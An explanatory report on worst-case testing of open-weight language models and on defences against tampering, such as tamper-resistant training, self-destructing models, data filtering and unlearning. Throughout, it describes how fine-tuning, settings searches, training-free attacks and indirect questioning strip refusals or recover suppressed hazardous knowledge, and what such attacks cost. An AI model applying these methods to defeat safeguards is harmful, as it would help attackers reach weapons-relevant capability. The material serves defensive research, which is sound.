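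More attempts might have helped an attacker more than further training. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws might manage that many, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

### What the gpt-oss study could not show

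Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests of gpt-oss-120b and concluded that the model didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after fine-tuning.

Part of the argument was that the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The margin was small in biology, where the two models did about equally well on SecureBio's tests. Only a month earlier, OpenAI had also begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

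Outsiders also couldn't easily check where High began. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it adopted. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for High, and OpenAI answered only that it had internal thresholds, which it didn't share. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI had used for o3 on which the model hadn't beaten the experts. Without a published threshold, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much a higher score on that test would have changed the decision.

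Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other research had found that more elaborate arrangements of tools and cooperating models improve results. They also didn't try to restore hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

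OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in its comparison the same way as gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk beyond that of models people could already download, but warned that a series of such releases could gradually lead to dangerous capabilities even if each one seemed to add little.

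### Tampering as a way to find hidden capability

A developer who searches for prompts that get harmful answers, instead of fine-tuning the model, cannot try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models process, than particles in the known universe. The worst answer the developer finds therefore shows only that the model can behave at least that badly.

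Engineers test structures under more stress than they should ever face in use. The researchers proposed doing the same for language models through tampering, which means changing the weights or changing the model's internal calculations while it runs. They used eight methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology, producing 65 altered versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering.

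The version that best combined suppressed knowledge with preserved general ability shows how misleading prompts alone can be:

| Condition | Score on hazardous biology questions |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70% |
| After suppressing the knowledge | 26% |
| After the best prompt-based attack | 28% |
| After the best tampering attack | 66% |

The model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so someone who tested it only with prompts would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Brief fine-tuning restored most of it. The one suppression method that largely withstood fine-tuning impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

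For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt-based attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private attack that most of the research team couldn't see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack for 60 of the 65 versions.

Anyone can tamper with an open-weight model, so the tampering test directly measures a threat that the model will face. Users of a hosted model usually can't change its weights, so for hosted models the test gives a cautious estimate of what a jailbreak discovered later might extract. That estimate may be too high if no prompt can reach the hidden knowledge, but it could also be too low, since fine-tuning recovered less than the private attack in five cases.

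Che and colleagues also found that some milder forms of tampering helped predict which models would be vulnerable to prompts. A developer could use this to decide which version of a hosted model needs more testing. But all the models came from one family and had 8 billion parameters, so the relationship may be different in much larger models.

### Worst-case tests in 2026

The models in these studies are now old, and OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss doesn't carry over to the more capable open-weight models of 2026. Thinking Machines, an American company founded by Mira Murati, released one called Inkling in July (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that refusals aren't a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. The company therefore fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply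 with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks.

The versions of Inkling trained to comply gave no new help beyond what existing open-weight models could provide. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which tried to draw out its weapons-related and hacking abilities. The company's account gives no scores. It describes training the models to comply, but it doesn't describe training them to get better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with its own models. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with further training.

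Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a larger model, on July 27, 2026, but the evidence on K3 comes from a version with its safeguards intact. In a joint evaluation described in *Guardrails Under Test*, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3 as a hosted model in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Forkast reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

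K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber work, so removing its refusals would probably not change the evaluation's result much, though specialized training might. The evaluation also didn't measure how much K3 could help with biological weapons if its safeguards were removed.

*Guardrails Under Test* claims that no major laboratory publishing open weights has said what its models can do once someone removes their safeguards. The gpt-oss and Inkling tests are counterexamples, although both used models smaller than K3. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for an individual to run at home.

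### Attackers with more time or money

A worst-case test can overestimate what weak attackers would achieve and underestimate what strong ones would. Wallace and colleagues point out that preparing some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have. A novice working alone would therefore probably get less from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI's result is only a lower bound on what could be achieved by a government with its own AI researchers, or by a novice who downloads that government's altered version.

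A group capable of making a released model more dangerous may not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains an open-weight model for its own work and then publishes the improved weights. These would help its customers with their research, but they would also help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. OpenAI treated this possibility as outside the scope of METR's review.

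Attackers also have more time than developers. OpenAI asked METR for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, which is understandable before a product launch, but attackers have years and can use training methods and specialist data that didn't exist at release. A developer should therefore say which attackers its test represents. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes classifying possible attackers before an open-weight release, which would make the developer's choice of attackers easier to examine.

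The developer also needs a margin of safety. In the earlier example of 1,000 would-be attackers and a threshold of 0.5 added successes a year, a model with no working safeguards stays within the threshold if it adds at most 0.05 percentage points to each person's chance of success. Suppose the developer's worst-case test implies an increase of 0.04 points, or 0.4 added successes a year. The model passes, but if someone later publishes a version that is 50% more helpful, the total rises to 0.6, above the threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behavior rigorously under realistic tampering, so for now the developer has to use judgment in setting the margin.

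## Training models to resist tampering

Cheap fine-tuning can undo refusal training, so several research groups have tried to train models in ways that make later harmful training fail. If this worked, it would be harder to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer could assume a lower chance that a stripped copy will circulate.

Fine-tuning happens in steps. At each step, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the training software calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. The software then calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker repeats this until the model complies or recovers suppressed knowledge, so researchers often measure tamper resistance by the number of steps a safeguard survives.

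### How Tampering Attack Resistance works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates attacks on a model while training it. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them, for example for 500 steps. They exclude jailbreaks, and they exclude attackers who could afford a large fraction of the model's original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

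The developer starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. To suppress knowledge relevant to weapons, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B until its internal representations of hazardous text, meaning the numbers it computes while processing that text, looked random. TAR then repeats the following cycle:

1. Copy the model's current weights.
2. Fine-tune the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
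3. Measure how far the attack succeeded.
4. Calculate which change to the original weights would have made the attack less successful.
5. Calculate which change would best preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
6. Apply a weighted combination of the two changes to the original weights, then discard the copy.

The outer loop includes everything outside the simulated attack, and it ran 750 times in the experiments on hazardous knowledge. The fourth step is the hardest, because it may not be feasible to trace how a small change to the starting weights would affect the result of the attack's 64 training steps. TAR uses an approximation: it calculates what change would make the attacked copy worse at the harmful task and applies that change to the original weights, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each of them.

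In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ; D_retain)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights that the developer is training and will release |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attack |
| E | The average over the simulated attacks |
| D_TR | Harmful material for checking whether an attack succeeded |
| L_TR | The tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack failed |
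| D_retain | Harmless material that the model should still handle well |
| L_retain | The retain loss, which is low when ordinary ability is intact |
| λ_TR and λ_retain | How much each of the two losses counts |

The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = average over x in D_retain of [L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next piece of text, so it rises if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text x. The other part grows with the square of the distance between the model's internal representations of x, h_θ(x), and those it had before tamper-resistance training began, h_θ₀(x). This penalizes changes that TAR makes to how the model processes harmless text.

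The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model when the attacker's loss was high, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell, so the attack soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded uncertainty, training the model to spread its predictions over many possible next words after a simulated attack rather than settle on the right one. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

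The two λ values determine how much ordinary ability can be lost in exchange for tamper resistance during TAR training. In the biology experiment, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change to the weights lowers the tamper-resistance loss by 0.1 and raises the retain loss by 0.3. The weighted total changes by −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, so the change counts as an improvement even though it harms ordinary ability more than it helps resistance.

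### What the original tests found

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge useful for weapons. Guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology version and 24 on each of the others, most of them 500 steps long. They also tested four other ways of suppressing the knowledge, and the table shows the one that best resisted the attacks.

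| Domain | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Best alternative after attacks (average) | Ordinary knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method, although ordinary knowledge fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. An average over attacks is a poor measure of security, because if 25 attacks fail and one works, the average looks excellent but an attacker can still use the one that works. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights, and against some attacks unlike those used in its training.

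TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against a TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Representation noising and self-destructing models

TAR takes a lot of compute to train because every cycle includes several simulated attacks. Representation noising does not simulate an attacker. It pushes the model's representations of harmful questions and answers toward random noise at every layer, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The aim is to remove the harmful information so that fine-tuning cannot recover it. The method's developers reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more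 than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

A self-destructing model lets the attacker proceed but ruins the result. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe one such method, SEAM, which adds this term to the training loss:

L_SD = sim(gradient of the harmful loss, gradient of the harmless loss)

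Cosine similarity (sim) is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes it toward −1, so each step that improves the model at the harmful task should make it worse at everything else, and an attacker who persists should end up with a broken model. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers and toward refusals. Its protection depends on the gradients staying opposed as the attack changes the weights.

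### What happened when others attacked the defences

Qi and colleagues retested representation noising and TAR on the models that the defences' developers had published. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which the developers had claimed both defences could withstand.

The original evaluation of representation noising removed all randomness from the attack, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues restored the randomness and ran each attack five times. At two attack strengths, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. When they replaced the original custom training software with a widely used alternative, the attacks broke the defence more consistently.

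They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biology model, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the model's score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the score before TAR. The original numbers fell within the range of the five runs, so they were not misreported. But a real attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, so a defence should get credit only for resisting attacks that fail repeatedly.

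A small change to the training settings then made the attack succeed almost every time. TAR's protection had come largely from instability. The first few steps of an attack changed the weights so much that training went wrong, and the new settings avoided this. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected one version of their loss because it stopped attackers only in the first few steps, and the version they chose seems to have kept some of that weakness.

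Even the starting score of 25% was misleading for the first TAR biology model. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. TAR's developers separately found that biology text had contaminated the harmless data for that model, and they released a corrected version. The corrected model no longer revealed its knowledge in chat format, but it often produced gibberish in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

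The damage went well beyond biology. The corrected model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, in line with the original paper, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on a programming test from 54.7% to 21.1%. The retain loss had preserved much more of the model's ability to pick answers from a list than its ability to write out a solution. Protecting against one danger had also weakened the model's refusals elsewhere. On one test, it complied with 32.2% of general harmful requests, up from 22.2%.

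Qi and colleagues report that an earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. The later version, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases and that researchers may yet improve them, but they object to broad claims. They recommend that developers specify which attacks a safeguard should withstand, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

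### TamperBench

Until recently, defences were also hard to compare, because each paper used its own attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Six attacks used malicious fine-tuning, two used harmless fine-tuning of the kind a business might do, and one altered the model's internal calculations while it ran.

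For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result. This matters because Qi and colleagues had found that a defence can look strong against some settings and fail against others.

They measured two things:

- **Harmfulness:** a score from 0 to 1 for whether the model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are.
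- **Ordinary ability:** the share of correct answers to 560 difficult questions on general knowledge and reasoning.

An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its ordinary ability. Without this limit, the search would have favored models that comply with every request but have little ability left. In one search without the limit, Qwen3-8B's ability score fell from 59% to 18%.

Every model had at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74. Hossain and colleagues compare models by their worst score over all nine attacks. These are some of the results, from most to least resistant:

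| Model | Worst-case harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with CRL | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct without an added defence | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.90 |

CRL is a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful answers. It lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

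TAR's lead came with a large loss of ordinary ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on ability, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The loss of ability may also explain part of TAR's lower harmfulness score, which depends partly on how specific and convincing an answer is.

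Answer quality also complicates comparisons between model families. Qwen3 models that had gone through the developer's full training were generally less harmful after tampering than the base versions. Llama 3 models showed the opposite pattern, apparently because the fully trained versions gave better answers to harmful requests once they stopped refusing.

For 14 of the 21 models, the strongest attack combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Attackers wouldn't need to combine them, though, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective, with an average harmfulness of 0.82 compared with 0.84. Preliminary tests gave no sign that larger models are more resistant. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples raised the harmfulness of Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

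Hossain and colleagues also applied each of seven defences to three models themselves. Four left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models for which they give that comparison. Two others cut the Llama models' ability scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The seventh, TAR, reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

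Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. They adjusted two of the defences to resist it. Booster reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A variant of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher whatever the adjustment. Defences like these may therefore be worth having against customers whose training data contains a few harmful examples, even though a determined attacker can defeat them.

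TAR's poor results on TamperBench don't directly contradict its best published results, which concern hazardous knowledge, because TamperBench tested refusals. TamperBench's results also don't cover models that never learned the hazardous material.

### Scoring the whole attack

TamperBench looks at a model after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also measure what happens along the way, testing the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point t they calculate

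score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is the product of the two, so a model can't score well by being safe but useless. The overall result, called the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of this score over the whole attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are in effect averages over the 500 steps.

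Suppose two models have a capability of 0.6 throughout an attack, and their safety eventually falls from 0.75 to 0.30. Their scores therefore fall from 0.45 to 0.18. If one fails at step 50 and the other at step 400, they have the same score at the end of the attack, but their average scores over the attack are about 0.21 and 0.40.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked 11 models, including three Llama 3 8B models with defences. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal calculations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. Representation rerouting disrupts a model's representations of hazardous knowledge.

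| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini, no added defence | 0.358 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last because its capability had collapsed to an average of 0.144. Its average safety of 0.917 is also suspicious. A model guessing at random would get 75% of the biology questions wrong, so one that gets about 92% wrong is probably often failing to give a usable answer.

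A model with no defence can rank first simply because it never learned much hazardous biology, and Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini's training data may explain its result. Latent adversarial training leads the undefended Llama model by only 0.005, on tests of 100 questions each, and the undefended model is a slightly newer version. That difference is too small to show that the defence works.

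### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues tested models defended with TAR or SEAM against attacks that need no training and take less compute than fine-tuning. These methods raised attackers' success rate from below 10% in nearly every test to between 16% and 96%. A developer who tests a defence only against fine-tuning may therefore greatly overestimate its strength, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that such tests use an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

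In reply, Kuo and colleagues propose ART, a defence that uses TAR's basic idea. During training, it simulates one of these cheaper attacks and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model is worse at producing harmful answers. On Google's small Gemma 3 1B model, ART reduced the success rate of that attack from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

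On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone did nothing to stop fine-tuning. Combining TAR and ART gave the best overall protection, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and the simulated type of attack 67% of the time. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require eliminating the harmful knowledge, because a defence that only suppresses it leaves it in the model for other methods to extract.

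### How much effort removal takes

Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, reports that the best result in independent tests is only several hundred steps.

An attack of several hundred steps costs very little on a small model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps in one experiment cost about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that price, a 500-step attack would cost $10, and an attacker who tried 40 different settings would spend $400, plus the cost of skilled labor.

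Each step of an attack costs more on a larger model, and nobody knows whether the attack would also need more steps. According to the post, there was no known rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size. If each step cost a thousand times as much, a 500-step attack would still cost $10,000, far less than the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed its simulated attacker could spend on gpt-oss.

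In the earlier example, the developer of an open-weight model had to be at least 91% confident that nobody would publish a working stripped copy within a year. A defence that adds several hundred steps might deter a hobbyist who would otherwise strip the model in ten minutes. But it can't justify that confidence when one skilled person with a few hundred or a few thousand dollars could defeat it and share the result.

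## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

Training a model to resist tampering tries to keep attackers from using hazardous knowledge that is already in the weights. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. If the model has the knowledge, an attacker only needs to remove its refusals. If it doesn't, the attacker has to find suitable text and train the model on it, and a novice may not know what to look for.

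In the earlier formula, refusal training lowers b, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, while filtering lowers s1, their chance of success with the model's full help. People could still remove the refusals from a filtered model and share the result, but the copy would be less useful to everyone who downloaded it.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training data

To test this approach, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text about hazardous biology. They screened the documents in two stages:

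1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase passed this way.
2. **Classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, examined the rest and rejected those it scored as hazardous. A harmless article that mentions pathogens could therefore fail the first stage and pass the second.

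Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The final phase of training covered the last 50 billion tokens and used more scientific and instructional text. The strictest filter removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. A second version let the classifier override the blocklist in the final phase, so it removed only 4.96% of documents there.

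The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, but many of these are easy to answer without that knowledge. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46%. So they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

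| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

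The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but when the options were shown, the blocklist removed only 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, but the model may also still have some hazardous knowledge. Filtering barely changed the models' ordinary abilities.

### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

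O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

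In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers acknowledge that a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect attackers' main obstacle to be getting good training data, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

That figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, because it includes the cost of writing test questions. The papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so someone willing to use a rougher selection could presumably collect papers for much less. Unpublished practical knowledge would be harder to obtain, but *Deep Ignorance* didn't test how much of it a model would need. A professional team that retrained a filtered model could also share the result, just as it could share a copy without refusals.

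The team tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data. This made little difference against fine-tuning attacks and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering behavior

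Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of ordinary ability. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

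Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test results can be misleading. The classifier that best identified hazardous documents in an AI-written test set made the filter worse when they added it as a second stage. The resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They left resistance to fine-tuning for future research, so their study is evidence that filtering reduces hazardous knowledge, but not that the reduction lasts after release.

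Filtering can backfire when the aim is to change a model's behavior. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on data covering many kinds of harm, including harassment, fraud and violence. They then tested how often the models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
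|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The above plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus explanations of why requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Adding warning tags to unsafe text during training, and steering answers away from those tags during use, reduced the rate to about 8%. Maini and colleagues conclude that models need to see harmful subjects in a suitable context to learn how to respond to them. But they tested only harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one of the filtered models with about 1,200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, it was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

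O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. A fact about a virus may appear in only a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. But a willingness to insult someone or attempt a harmful task doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn it from a great deal of ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues also report that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

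Filtering out knowledge doesn't have to make refusal training harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data and then taught the models to refuse medical questions. The best filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests, apparently because it only had to recognize that a subject was unfamiliar. Its filter removed individual words and phrases, whereas a model trained with whole documents removed often refused ordinary requests as well.

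### Unlearning often hides knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. It is much cheaper than filtering the data and training again, and developers can use it when they discover a danger only after training. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal representations while harmless text produces nearly the same ones as before.

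A low score after unlearning doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone, as Che and colleagues' tampering tests showed. One way to check is to retrain the model on some of the suppressed facts, then ask about others that were not in the retraining data. If the model can now answer correctly, some of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Several tests in 2026 found that models could recover supposedly forgotten knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest retraining raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B models on biology and cybersecurity questions they had supposedly forgotten. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points after the unlearning method RMU and by 30 after a variant of it. Some other models seemed to resist retraining only because unlearning had damaged their general abilities.

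Attackers may not need to retrain a model to recover suppressed knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several connected facts often recovered more of it than direct questions. Unlearning had apparently blocked direct recall of a fact but left related facts from which the model could infer it.

Newer unlearning methods reduce how much knowledge an attack can recover, but they don't prevent recovery entirely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had forgotten equally well before an attack, and the attack recovered less knowledge from those that used the paper's method. A developer still can't treat unlearned material as if the model had never seen it.

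### Finer filters and suppression during training

Much of the evidence on how the effect of filtering changes with model size comes from experiments on medicine. Small models contain too little knowledge about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Token removal can delete a sentence about a disease from a history article and keep the rest.

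Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. After training with tokens removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing documents was equivalent to a thirtyfold reduction in compute.

These figures describe the models before an attack. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the model with tokens removed from its training data needed 13 times as much text as an unlearned model to match the unfiltered one. The model with documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model.

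Filtering may work better when combined with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they then took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one:

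| Protection on a model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Removing documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, but 2.09 million tokens would still take only about seven minutes at the speed of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a much larger model.

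Filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens of retraining in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different models, subjects and definitions of success. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, long before it learns the facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on factual questions. A claim that a filter withstands a certain amount of retraining therefore means little unless the developer says what counts as recovery.

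### Larger models and missing facts

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. It cites evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information, so a large model might work out some of what a filter removed.

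A commenter on an online thread by *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author puts this objection more strongly, arguing that a truly intelligent model that knew chemistry and biology could easily work out how explosives or biological weapons function. This is more convincing for general principles than for details learned through experiments. Knowing chemistry isn't enough to determine which of several plausible laboratory procedures fails in practice. Still, a model that reasons well needs fewer of the missing facts, so results from small models may overstate the protection for more capable ones.

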